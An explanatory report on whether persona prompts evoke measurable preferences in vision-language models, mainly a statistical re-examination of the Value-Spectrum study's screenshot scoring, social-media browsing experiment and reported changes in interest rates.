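# Persona prompts and measurable preferences in vision-language models

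## What a persona prompt is and what counts as a preference

A persona prompt is a short text that tells an AI model to answer as a described person, such as a pet owner or a schoolteacher in Toronto. Researchers use these prompts to make a model stand in for people, for instance in user studies or simulated opinion surveys. Much of this work uses models that handle only text. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text and answers in text, so a researcher can show it a photograph and ask whether the person in the prompt would like it. In *Value-Spectrum*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this with screenshots from short social media videos and concluded that "even basic prompts can evoke detectable preferences".

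That conclusion is ambiguous, because a model's answers may change with the persona without reflecting a preference, and a preference that appears in one session may be gone in the next. Knowing how a VLM produces an answer helps to tell these cases apart.

### From picture to answer

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a common design, used in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small connecting network then compresses every two-by-two block of these lists into one visual token. (A token is the unit a language model processes; in text it is a word or a piece of one.) The visual tokens go into the language model's input next to the prompt's tokens, and the model treats them like any others, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL. The model produces its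 answer one token at a time. The answer is always text, and the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) points out that VLMs of this kind never generate visual tokens. Other VLMs use cross-attention layers, which let the language model draw on the image features without placing them in the same sequence as the text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) presents cross-attention as the typical arrangement.

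In the Qwen design, the image encoder processes only the picture, so the persona text can affect only what the language model does afterwards. The order of the prompt limits even that. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that a mask inside the language model stops each token from drawing on later tokens. If the image comes before the persona text, the image tokens are therefore processed exactly as they would be without a persona. Consistent with this, Chen (2026) reports in *Telling Is Not Seeing* that describing blurred vision in the prompt left recognition unchanged in all 14 models he tested, while blurring the photo itself lowered it.

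The last step involves chance. For each possible next token $i$ the model computes a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how randomly the model picks each token. Suppose a model is shown a still from a video in which a woman washes a muddy stray dog, and is asked "Are you interested in this picture?" If at $T=1$ it gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.40, a hundred runs will produce about 60 yeses. At $T=0.7$ they will produce about 64. At $T=0$ the software always takes the most likely token, so all hundred answers will be "yes".

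At temperature zero, a model always gives its most probable answer. On a yes-or-no question, a persona that raises the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.75 therefore changes no answers, while one that raises it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes every answer. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, a text-only study, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) ran each prompt 300 times at temperature 0 and 300 times at 0.7, which at least shows whether a result depends on temperature.

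### What the persona text looks like

The shortest persona prompts are one line long. Chen used "You have low vision". Rozen and colleagues added a sentence that begins "Answer as a person that is" and ends with a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws". For the dog picture, a one-line prompt could be "You are a pet owner."

Li and colleagues used a somewhat longer form, a numbered list of first-person statements. In their printed example the person lives in Toronto, likes the fries at McDonald's, has parents from Japan, teaches at an elementary school and loves to shop. The prompt then asks whether the model is interested in the picture. For a still about the first day of school, GPT-4o answered yes and gave the teaching job as its reason. A pet owner in the same form might look like this (the statements are invented):

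> You are a person with certain traits, and these statements describe you: 1. I have two dogs. 2. I work in a bank. 3. I grew up by the sea. 4. I cook on Sundays. 5. My sister lives in Spain. Are you interested in the content of this picture? Answer yes or no.

Only one of the five statements relates to the picture, and none mentions a value. Li and colleagues expect a pet-owner persona to put more weight on benevolence, meaning kindness and care for others. That may well be true of pet owners, but it is an inference about people that is not in the prompt.

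To see what a persona adds, a researcher needs a no-persona baseline, which uses the same model, image and question without the persona text. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), which used text-only tasks, treats a chatbot's default behaviour as a persona too, that of the helpful assistant. In one model, scores for 200 tasks with the added line "You are a helpful assistant." correlated at 0.975 with the scores without it. Comparing a pet-owner persona with the baseline therefore means comparing it with an assistant persona.

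Persona prompts also get much of their effect from training. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a final training stage in which the developers rewarded the model for following explicit instructions and, on subjective questions, for giving answers that people find helpful and well put. A model trained this way should change its answers when a prompt tells it to be somebody else.

### Stated and revealed preference

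In this report, a preference is a consistent tendency to favour some options over others under stated conditions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for language models, "stable dispositions to choose", and takes no position on whether the models have experiences. A model can have preferences in this sense without liking anything the way a person does.

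Economists have long distinguished what people say they prefer from what they choose, because the two often differ. A stated preference is the answer to a question such as "Do you like this picture?" A revealed preference is inferred from a choice, such as watching a video about dogs rather than one about sports cars.

Researchers disagree about how to distinguish stated from revealed preferences in a language model. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) counts a model's endorsement of abstract principles as stated, and its decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios as revealed. Wang and colleagues object that these scenarios are still hypothetical, since a model that chooses to divert a trolley in a thought experiment doesn't actually divert one. In their own experiments, the model names one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then has to carry out that task. Extra work may not be a burden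 to a model in any meaningful sense, but the choice does determine what the model does next.

By either standard, an answer to "Are you interested in this picture?" is a stated preference. In Li and colleagues' study, a yes also kept the video playing and a no skipped it. But their simple prompt asked only about interest and did not mention skipping, so it gave no indication that the answer was a choice between videos.

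A forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two options, gives the same kind of result whether the preference is strong, weak or absent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that allowing neutral answers to the stated-preference questions filtered out weak comparisons and brought the stated rankings much closer to forced-choice revealed behaviour. When the revealed-preference questions also allowed them, many models repeatedly answered "depends" or "equal preference", and the correlation between stated and revealed preferences fell to about zero or below. Some of the apparent gap between models' stated preferences and their choices therefore comes from the format of the questions.

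### The ten Schwartz values

To say that a persona makes a model "more benevolent", one needs a scale that includes benevolence. Many researchers take theirs from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory describes ten broad motivations. These form a circle in the order listed below, with the last next to the first.

| Value | What it aims at | Broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
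| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Keeping to rules and expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Conservation |
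| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible and opposite ones conflict, so somebody who prizes self-direction tends to prize stimulation as well, and to care less about conformity. To draw the circle, psychologists ask many people how important each value is, compute the correlation between every pair of values, and place the values on a flat map so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. With human answers, the map is roughly circular. A newer version of the theory divides the ten values into 19. The human data that Rozen and colleagues use for comparison cover 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

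Much of the scale's appeal is that the same structure has appeared in hundreds of human samples, and that people across cultures rank the values similarly, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. Researchers can also use the circle to predict how a prompt will affect values it doesn't target. If a prompt raises benevolence, universalism should rise too and power should fall. Checking all three is a far stricter test than checking benevolence alone.

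Psychologists subtract each person's average rating before comparing values, because the ratings of someone who marks everything as very important show no priorities. A VLM that says yes to nearly every picture presents the same problem. A yes to a picture also measures values less directly than a questionnaire item does, because someone must first decide which value the picture represents, such as benevolence for a woman washing a dog.

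### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

"Persona prompts evoke preferences" can stand for any of these claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The persona prompt changes the model's answers detectably.
2. The change expresses a preference or a value, beyond topic matching or obedience to the instruction.
3. The answers reveal a persona that persists.

The easiest claim to show is that the persona changes the model's answers. The test is to ask the same question about the dog picture with and without the pet-owner text, enough times to distinguish a real change from random variation in sampling. Suppose the model says yes in 60 of 100 runs without the persona and in 75 of 100 with it. The standard error of that difference is about 6.5 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is probably real. With 20 runs on each side, the standard error is nearly 15 points, and the same gap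 could easily be luck. In both cases, the result applies only to that picture.

Persona prompts can have large effects. In *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026), prompts for high extraversion raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on a personality questionnaire from 3.38 to 5.00, and prompts for low extraversion lowered it to 1.13. *Persona Lenses* (2026) uses a more controlled design. It gives a VLM the same page screenshot with one of two personas that differ in a single interest, and the VLM returns the path a reader's eyes would take. The obvious explanation for any difference between the paths is then that interest.

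Calling the change a preference requires more evidence, because there are simpler explanations. The persona mentions dogs and the picture contains one, so the model could answer yes by matching topics alone. It may also be following the prompt's instruction to answer as a pet owner. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* (2026) adds that differences between personas can come from surface wording or from stereotypes. In this case, the model could be drawing on the stereotype that pet owners are kind.

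Adding more pictures can separate some of these explanations. Besides the woman washing the stray, the test could include a champion dog with its trophy, a nurse helping an old man to his feet and a man polishing a sports car. If the pet-owner text raises the yes-rate (the share of pictures that get a yes) for both dog pictures and leaves it unchanged for the nurse picture, the model is matching topics. If the rate rises for the washing and nursing pictures and falls for the trophy and car pictures, the pattern looks like a shift towards benevolence and away from achievement and power.

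Obedience is harder to rule out, since every persona prompt is an instruction, but researchers can look at cases that the instruction leaves open. Gilg and colleagues, who used only text tasks, gave their models prompts such as "You love math; you find cheese tedious" and then offered a maths problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't specify how much the love of maths should count against the boredom with cheese, so the weighting has to come from the model. They acknowledge that their evidence does not rule out every explanation based on instruction-following.

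Rozen and colleagues compared the map of values from each model's answers with the human map by summing the squared distances between matching points, so zero would be a perfect fit. Without a persona, the totals ranged from 0.42 to 0.92. With a one-line prompt that named a single value, they fell to between 0.10 and 0.23. The models did much more than repeat the instruction, because they also gave high scores to values next to the named one on the circle of values and low scores to distant ones, although the prompt did not mention them. But a model trained on a great deal of writing about people could fill in the questionnaire from its knowledge of how such a person would answer, and Chen argues that this knowledge is what personas draw out of VLMs. It would count as a preference only if it also guided the model's choices, which a questionnaire cannot show.

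To test whether a preference persists, a researcher checks whether the same pet-owner text yields the same profile with new pictures, a reworded question, a fresh session or another task. The researcher has to supply the text again in each session, because a VLM carries nothing over from one session to the next unless a developer adds some form of memory. Coherence within one session is weaker evidence of persistence, because each answer can draw on the ones before it. Rozen and colleagues put all 57 questionnaire items into a single session, so their results have this limitation.

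A model's scores can vary between sets of pictures even without a persona. Li and colleagues published two sets of no-persona scores, each from a different sample of screenshots. For stimulation, GPT-4o's share of liked screenshots was 56% in one sample and 98% in the other. For power, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share was 50% in one and 90% in the other. The choice of screenshots may explain much of these differences, so a pet-owner profile from a single set of pictures could reflect the pictures as much as the persona.

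## How Value-Spectrum tested basic persona prompts

Value-Spectrum consists of two experiments. In the first, Li and colleagues measured models' default preferences by showing them a fixed set of screenshots without assigning them a persona. In the second, they gave the models personas and let them browse live video feeds. The claim about basic persona prompts is based only on the second experiment.

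Li and colleagues published the study in July 2025, in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus are commercial models. The other two, CogVLM and Blip-2, are openly available research models.

### The screenshots and their value labels

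The researchers collected the pictures with a VLM-driven program that moved at random through TikTok, Instagram and YouTube Shorts. For each video, the program saved the link, the platform, the posting date and one screenshot, taken two seconds in because the researchers expected most short videos to have reached their main subject by then. The collection covers 50,191 videos posted between 31 July and 31 October 2024, with 39% from TikTok, 32% from Instagram and 29% from YouTube.

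The screenshots weren't labelled with values, so Li and colleagues used CLIP to link them to Schwartz's ten values. CLIP is a model that converts pictures and text into vectors (lists of numbers), so that a picture lies close to words that describe it. The researchers generated keywords with help from GPT-4o, settled on ten for each value, and searched the collection for screenshots close to each keyword. The keywords for benevolence include "charity", "rescuer" and "gift", and those for power include "wealth", "throne" and "war". Some of the links are loose. For example, "leash" is a keyword for conformity, so a picture of a dog on a leash could easily count towards conformity, although the researchers expect a pet owner to put more weight on benevolence.

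They also counted how many videos lay within a distance of 1.5 of each keyword, and found achievement, hedonism and power common and tradition rare. That cutoff may be very generous. If both vectors have length one, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Two unrelated vectors, at right angles to each other, are then only 1.41 apart and would still count as a match. (Some search software reports the squared distance, and 1.5 would then be a real restriction.)

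To check whether the screenshots represented their videos, the researchers drew 500 at random from each platform and recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Three workers watched each video and judged whether the screenshot represented its main content, which gave 4,500 ratings. They judged that 90.4% of the screenshots did and 8.8% did not. This supports using a still in place of a video, but the workers were not asked about the value labels, such as whether a picture retrieved for "rescuer" has anything to do with benevolence.

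### Scores without a persona

Each model received five screenshots per keyword, or 50 per value and 500 in all. The prompt said "You are scrolling on video shorts and see this screenshot" and asked whether the content was interesting. It also asked what made the picture interesting and what it showed, but only the yes-or-no answer counted. A model's score for a value is the percentage of that value's screenshots for which it answered yes. The averages below come from the ten scores printed for each model.

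| Model | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 96.1 | Self-direction, 99 | Power, 88 |
| CogVLM | 95.2 | Benevolence and achievement, 99 | Self-direction, 90 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | Self-direction, 96 | Achievement, 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2 | Hedonism, 86 | Power, 56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.6 | Achievement, 66 | Power, 42 |
| Blip-2 | 21.6 | Self-direction, power and security, 28 | Hedonism, 10 |

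Li and colleagues see a general leaning towards hedonism and self-direction, with less interest in conformity and power. The leaning is slight, since the six-model averages for the ten values range only from 65 for power to 74 for self-direction. The models' averages across all values range from 22 to 96, so most of the variation in the scores comes from how readily a model answers yes to anything. The researchers did not subtract each model's average to correct for this.

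The scores also vary widely within a single value. For benevolence, Claude answered yes to all five "altruism" pictures but to only one of the five "donation" pictures. A picture can be interesting for reasons unrelated to values. GPT-4o answered yes to every "hurricane" picture, which raised its score for stimulation, and to four of the five "war" pictures, which raised its score for power.

In a side experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude describe 500 screenshots, then asked text-only versions of the same models the preference question, with the description in place of the picture. Claude's average score was 75 with the pictures and 98 with its own descriptions. Gemini's rose from 55 to 93, while GPT-4o's fell slightly, from 95 to 91. The same screenshots therefore gave Claude and Gemini quite different value profiles as text than as images. A description focuses on whatever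 is notable in a picture, which may make dull content sound more interesting than it looks.

### Browsing with a persona

For the persona experiment, the researchers had the models browse the live sites instead of using the stored screenshots. The personas came from Persona-Chat, a 2018 dataset of short self-descriptions made for chatbot research. Many of the statements are biographical trivia. In one printed prompt, the person's father drove a taxi in the 1970s, an uncle worked on fishing boats in Florida, and the person has been to Canada twice. The online documentation for Value-Spectrum mentions different personas, such as an adventurous spirit or somebody who respects tradition. It would be much easier to predict a value profile from those descriptions than from the biographical details in the printed prompt.

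Under the Simple strategy, a session went like this:

1. The program opened the feed, let the first video play for two seconds and took a screenshot.
2. The model received the screenshot with the list of persona statements and had to decide, yes or no, whether it was interested in the content.
3. After a yes, the program left the video running for 45 seconds and then scrolled down. After a no, it scrolled down at once.
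4. The platform chose further videos, partly on the basis of what the account had watched, and the program repeated the steps until it had shown the model 100 videos.

The printed prompt also asked for a reason and for the number of the trait that the picture "alludes to". This encourages the model to match the picture's topic to one of the statements, whatever its values. The answers were also not always coherent. GPT-4o's stated reason for rejecting one video was that it related to none of the persona's traits, but it entered trait 4, the teaching job, where the instructions called for "NA".

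The models never liked or commented on a video, so the platforms had to base their recommendations on viewing behaviour. Li and colleagues cite the companies' explanations of their recommendations as evidence that this is possible. TikTok's explanation mentions videos that a user watches in full or skips, and YouTube's mentions watch history. The Instagram passage concerns how often a user views an account's stories, which is weaker evidence that lingering on a short video affects recommendations.

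The idea behind the design is a feedback loop. A model with a pet-owner persona should answer yes to pet videos and stay on them. The platform should respond by offering more pet videos, and the model should then answer yes more often. The researchers therefore measured success by the growth in yes answers from the first 50 videos of a session to the last 50:

$$I_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{L_k-F_k}{F_k}$$

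Here $N$ is the number of trials (10), and $k$ is the number of the trial. $F_k$ is the number of yes answers to the first 50 videos of trial $k$, and $L_k$ is the number to the last 50. (The paper defines each count as a sum of running totals of yes answers over the 50 videos. That would count an early yes many times, so a plain count is almost certainly intended.) The fraction is the relative change within one trial, and $I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of these changes.

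Averaging the changes can give a different result from pooling the answers. Suppose the yes answers go from 10 to 13 in one trial and from 4 to 2 in another. The changes are +30% and −50%, so $I_{\text{avg}}$ is −10%, although the total number of yes answers rose from 14 to 15. The formula is also undefined for a trial in which the first 50 videos get no yes answers. In 26 of the study's 30 reported results, the printed change is the change between the two pooled rates, so the tables don't seem to follow the formula.

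### The questionnaire strategy

For the second way of prompting, the Inductive Scoring Questionnaire, the researchers kept the feed and the 45-second rule and replaced the single yes-or-no question. The model now had to answer several questions about each screenshot "as this person", and the program worked out from the answers whether to stay:

$$S = 100\times\frac{r_1+r_2+r_3+r_4+10\,(y_1+y_2)}{60}$$

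$S$ is the score in percent, and $r_1$ to $r_4$ are ratings from 1 to 10. They measure how visually appealing the screenshot is ($r_1$), how strongly it stimulates curiosity ($r_2$), how much emotional connection it creates ($r_3$) and how likely the video is to offer valuable information or entertainment ($r_4$). The paper calls $r_4$ "value expectation", but it is unrelated to Schwartz's values. The other two terms are 1 for yes and 0 for no. They record whether the persona would typically watch such a video ($y_1$) and whether the screenshot creates a wish to start watching immediately ($y_2$). A seventh question, which does not affect the score, asks which persona statement the screenshot appeals to most. The program stayed on the video if the score exceeded a threshold, which was 60 in the printed example.

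That example uses the taxi driver's child. GPT-4o gave ratings of 6, 7, 5 and 6 and answered yes twice, so the sum is $6+7+5+6+10+10 = 44$. As a percentage of 60, this is a score of 73.3, well above the threshold. The paper reports 73.75, which no set of whole-number ratings can produce with this formula.

The two yes-or-no answers strongly affect whether the program keeps watching. If both are yes, the four ratings only have to average a little over 4. If both are no, the ratings have to total at least 37 out of 40. A model that rates everything a 5 will therefore stay on a video if it answers yes to both questions and leave otherwise.

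### Results

The study's tables cover five of the six models. Li and colleagues report that the sixth, Blip-2, showed no engagement and no sign of playing a role. For the other five, the table below gives the percentage of the first 50 and last 50 videos that each model judged interesting, and the relative change between the two.

| Platform and model | Simple: first 50 | Simple: last 50 | Simple: change | Questionnaire: first 50 | Questionnaire: last 50 | Questionnaire: change |
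|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TikTok** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 11.8 | +55.3% | 3.6 | 4.0 | +11.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.0 | 23.2 | +16.0% | 10.8 | 16.4 | +51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.8 | 12.4 | −21.5% | 12.7 | 16.0 | +26.0% |
| CogVLM | 45.2 | 51.2 | +13.3% | 66.2 | 69.0 | +4.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 6.0 | 6.2 | +3.3% | 19.6 | 19.2 | −2.0% |
| **YouTube** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 9.6 | −4.0% | 11.4 | 12.8 | +12.3% |
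| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.0 | 27.2 | +8.8% | 20.0 | 23.4 | +17.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.8 | 22.6 | −8.9% | 15.6 | 21.2 | +35.9% |
| CogVLM | 61.0 | 64.0 | +4.9% | 81.0 | 81.0 | 0.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 13.6 | 13.4 | −1.5% | 42.0 | 42.8 | +1.9% |
| **Instagram** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 22.4 | 20.2 | −9.8% | 13.4 | 15.6 | +16.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.8 | 22.8 | −18.0% | 15.8 | 16.8 | +6.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.8 | 16.8 | +6.3% | 8.6 | 9.4 | +9.3% |
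| CogVLM | 53.6 | 49.4 | −7.8% | 56.4 | 56.8 | +0.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 11.4 | 9.8 | −14.0% | 46.8 | 44.0 | −6.0% |

Four of these changes differ from the printed ones, because the printed ones don't follow from the rates beside them. One is CogVLM's on YouTube under the Simple strategy. The others are Claude's three under the questionnaire, printed as 26.3% for TikTok, 34.9% for YouTube and 8.5% for Instagram. Claude's differences are small, but its TikTok rate of 12.7% doesn't fit ten trials, which give 500 videos in each half, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points. Nineteen yeses out of 150 followed by 24 out of 150 would give 12.7%, 16.0% and exactly the printed rise of 26.3%. Claude's TikTok figures may come from only three trials, though this is a guess from the arithmetic.

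The relative changes look more dramatic than the counts behind them. GPT-4o's 55% rise on TikTok, the largest in the table, was from 38 yeses in 500 videos to 59. CogVLM gained more yeses on TikTok, going from 226 to 256, but this was a rise of only 13% because it started so high. Under the questionnaire, GPT-4o's 11% rise on TikTok was from 18 yeses to 20. The tables give no margins of error.

The strategy also changed how often the models accepted videos. Among the first 50 videos on Instagram, Qwen-VL-Plus accepted 11% under the Simple strategy and 47% under the questionnaire, while Claude's rate fell from 16% to 9%. GPT-4o rated 86.5% of the screenshots as interesting without a persona, but accepted only 4% to 22% of the videos in the feeds. The persona may have lowered its acceptance rate, but so may the changes in the question and the pictures. The study reports no browsing sessions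 without a persona for comparison.

### What Li and colleagues concluded

Li and colleagues summarise the Simple strategy by saying that basic prompts can evoke detectable preferences. Under that strategy, the yes-rate rose in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and platform and fell in 8. They acknowledge that the results were uneven, describing TikTok as the platform where role-playing worked best, particularly for GPT-4o and CogVLM, and YouTube and Instagram as less suitable, with modest gains or even declines. They suggest that differences in content, user behaviour or recommendation algorithms could be responsible. Their conclusion therefore applies only to some models on some platforms, which became interested in more of the videos as a session went on.

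Value-Spectrum also concludes that CogVLM excelled at adopting preferences specific to its role and that Qwen-VL-Plus did so only partly. The conclusion about CogVLM is hard to reconcile with the table. Under the Simple strategy, the model accepted about half of what it saw on TikTok and Instagram and more than 60% on YouTube, which is a lot for a persona defined by a handful of biographical facts.

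The change was higher under the questionnaire than under the Simple strategy in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and platform, including two of Qwen-VL-Plus's three. Value-Spectrum claims improvement for all models and platforms except Qwen-VL-Plus, but its tables show a lower change for GPT-4o, CogVLM and Qwen-VL-Plus on TikTok, and for CogVLM on YouTube. The improvement is clearest for Gemini and Claude, which did better on all three platforms. On TikTok, Claude went from a decline of 22% to a gain of 26%. Twelve of the 15 changes under the questionnaire were positive, which is stronger evidence of the persona's influence than the Simple strategy provides. But the questionnaire is no longer a basic prompt, since it repeatedly reminds the model of the persona and asks for six separate judgements before the program decides.

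The researchers name two limitations. Schwartz's ten values are only one way to describe preferences, and the researchers suggest adding other value systems and broader cultural perspectives. A single frame can also misrepresent a video with complex scenes or rapid cuts. They considered using several frames but decided against it for the browsing experiment, because the extra processing would have let most videos play to the end before the model answered. The platform would then have recorded similar viewing times for accepted and rejected videos. Neither limitation addresses the pet-owner prediction. The browsing results don't sort yes answers by value, so they cannot show whether a pet owner's yes answers went to benevolence.

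A literature search found no repetition of the browsing experiment on current models, but *Persona Lenses* offers some related evidence from newer ones. It measures a persona's effect by how much longer the simulated gaze rests on a section when the persona loves the subject than when it dislikes it. With the same basic prompt, a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) showed less than a third of the effect of a model with 32 billion. When the small model was first made to write down what the persona would look at, it came close to the large one. That fits the gains Gemini and Claude made with the questionnaire, which also has the model spell out the persona's reactions, although *Persona Lenses* measures where a persona would look rather than what it would like.

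## Whether the reported changes exceed chance and what they measure

The yes-rate can rise between the first and last 50 videos of a session because of the persona, a change in the feed, or chance. Chance is the easiest to check. Li and colleagues reported no significance tests, so the calculations below were done for this report. They assume ten trials for each combination of model and platform, which gives 500 videos in each half.

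### One comparison in full

Take GPT-4o's rise on TikTok under the Simple strategy, from 38 yes answers in 500 videos to 59. A two-proportion test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the true yes-rate were the same in both halves. The best estimate of that shared rate comes from pooling the halves:

$$\hat p=\frac{38+59}{500+500}=0.097$$

The standard error of the difference, if nothing had changed, is then

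$$SE=\sqrt{0.097\times 0.903\times\left(\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{500}\right)}=0.0187$$

and the test statistic is the observed difference divided by this error:

$$z=\frac{0.118-0.076}{0.0187}=2.24$$

Chance alone would produce a $z$ at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 2.5% of the time, so the result passes the usual 5% level (a threshold of $|z| = 1.96$). The size of the relative rise is still very uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 129%.

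The same test gives a $z$ of 0.33 for GPT-4o's rise from 18 to 20 on TikTok under the questionnaire. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in four.

### All 30 comparisons

The table gives $z$ for every combination. Positive values are rises, and bold marks those beyond 1.96.

| Model | Simple: TikTok | Simple: YouTube | Simple: Instagram | Questionnaire: TikTok | Questionnaire: YouTube | Questionnaire: Instagram |
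|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **2.24** | −0.21 | −0.85 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.23 | 0.79 | −1.82 | **2.58** | 1.30 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.54 | −0.82 | 0.43 | 1.49 | **2.29** | 0.44 |
| CogVLM | 1.90 | 0.98 | −1.33 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.82 | −0.16 | 0.26 | −0.89 |

Claude's 1.49 is doubtful because its printed rate doesn't fit 500 videos. If it came from three trials, $z$ would be about 0.8.

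One of the seven increases in yes-rate under the Simple strategy is significant at the 5% level, as are two of the 12 under the questionnaire. With this many tests, some should be significant by chance. If no yes-rate had really changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one significant result in 15 tests. In 30 tests, the expected number would be 1.5, and the chance of three or more would be about 19%.

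The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple tests by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 30 tests, a result is significant only if chance would produce one at least as strong no more than 0.17% of the time. For the strongest result in the table, Gemini's on TikTok, that figure is about 1%, so none of the 30 is significant after the correction. Bonferroni would be too strict for a result that the researchers had predicted. However, Li and colleagues single out GPT-4o and TikTok when they discuss their results, and they don't present this as a prediction made beforehand.

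The tests are also too weak to show that a persona has no effect. If a model's yes-rate starts at 20%, it has to change by about five percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A persona could easily have a smaller effect, which these data would usually not detect.

Adding up the counts gives a more sensitive test. Under the Simple strategy, the models gave 1,800 yes answers to the first 7,500 videos and 1,803 to the last 7,500 across all platforms. The total rose from 473 to 524 on TikTok and fell from 655 to 595 on Instagram. The Instagram fall is slightly harder to attribute to chance ($z=-2.07$) than the TikTok rise ($z=1.95$). If the personas caused the TikTok rise, there must also be an explanation for why the same method produced a fall of about the same size on Instagram.

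### The direction of the questionnaire results

The questionnaire gives better evidence, because its changes mostly point the same way. Leaving out CogVLM's zero on YouTube, 12 of 14 changes are rises. A sign test treats each change as a coin toss and ignores its size. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

$$2\times\frac{\binom{14}{12}+\binom{14}{13}+\binom{14}{14}}{2^{14}}=2\times\frac{91+14+1}{16384}\approx 0.013$$

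Yes answers also rose in total, from 2,056 to 2,162 out of 7,000 videos (29.4% to 30.9%), excluding Claude's doubtful TikTok figures. The increase is small, but with a $z$ of about 2.3, chance does not explain it very well.

The sign test assumes that the 14 changes are independent, but they are not. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude each rose on all three platforms, so whatever makes one of these models rise on TikTok may also make it rise on YouTube. If each model counts only once, four of the five rose overall and Qwen-VL-Plus fell. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time. The correct p-value probably lies between 0.013 and 0.375, so the consistent direction is a reason to repeat the experiment with more models.

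The questionnaire's advantage over the Simple strategy is also uncertain. Over the same 14 combinations, the number of yes answers rose by 106 under the questionnaire and by 20 under the Simple strategy. The difference of 86 has a standard error of about 66, so it could well be due to chance.

### Ten sessions rather than 500 videos

The 500 videos come from ten sessions, and videos in the same session share a persona, an account and a feed. All of these calculations except the sign test nevertheless treat the videos as independent evidence. For example, if the platform happens to show a batch of back-to-school videos in the second half of one session with a schoolteacher persona, and the model answers yes to 20 of them, these calculations count that one coincidence as 20 separate yes answers.

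Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of videos in each half of a session (50) and $\rho$ is the correlation between the answers to any two of them. Only correlation that is peculiar to one half matters here. A persona that makes the model say yes more often throughout a session raises both halves equally and cancels out.

Even a very small correlation would make the significant results nonsignificant. GPT-4o's rise on TikTok is no longer significant at the 5% level once $\rho$ reaches 0.007, and Gemini's once it reaches about 0.015. Recommendation feeds tend to show similar videos in clusters, so correlations of this size are quite plausible.

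A better test would use the ten differences between halves, one for each trial. The study's tables give only totals, but the original files should contain the necessary data, because the *Usage* page of Value-Spectrum's documentation lists the model's decision among the columns saved for each video.

Li and colleagues' own formula does work trial by trial, but it averages relative changes, which can show a rise when counts are small even if the underlying rate is constant. If one trial goes from two yes answers to four and another goes from four to two, the changes of +100% and −50% average to +25%, although the total stays the same. If a model's true yes-rate were a constant 7.6%, GPT-4o's starting rate on TikTok, the formula would give an average rise of about 30%, excluding trials with no yes answers in the first half, for which it is undefined. At 3.6%, GPT-4o's starting rate under the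 questionnaire, the chance that the formula would be undefined for at least one of ten trials is better than 80%.

The printed changes mostly avoid this bias, because they follow the pooled rates instead.

### The platform's part in the result

Even a rise well beyond chance would be hard to interpret, because the measure depends on the platform as well as the model. The yes-rate $Y$ in one half of a session is

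$$Y=\sum_c s_c\,q_c$$

where $s_c$ is the share of the feed devoted to topic $c$ and $q_c$ is the probability that the model says yes to a video on that topic. The persona can change $q_c$ directly. But the model has the same persona in both halves of the session, so if its tastes stay constant, any change in $Y$ beyond luck comes from the feed.

The percentage rise in the yes-rate is a poor measure of how strong a preference is, because it also depends on how the platform changes the feed. With a pet-owner persona, for example, a model might answer yes to 90% of pet videos and 5% of everything else. If pet videos go from 5% of the feed to 10%, the yes-rate goes from 9.25% to 13.5%, a rise of 46%. If the platform doesn't react and the share stays at 5%, the expected rise is zero, although the model favours pet videos equally strongly in both cases.

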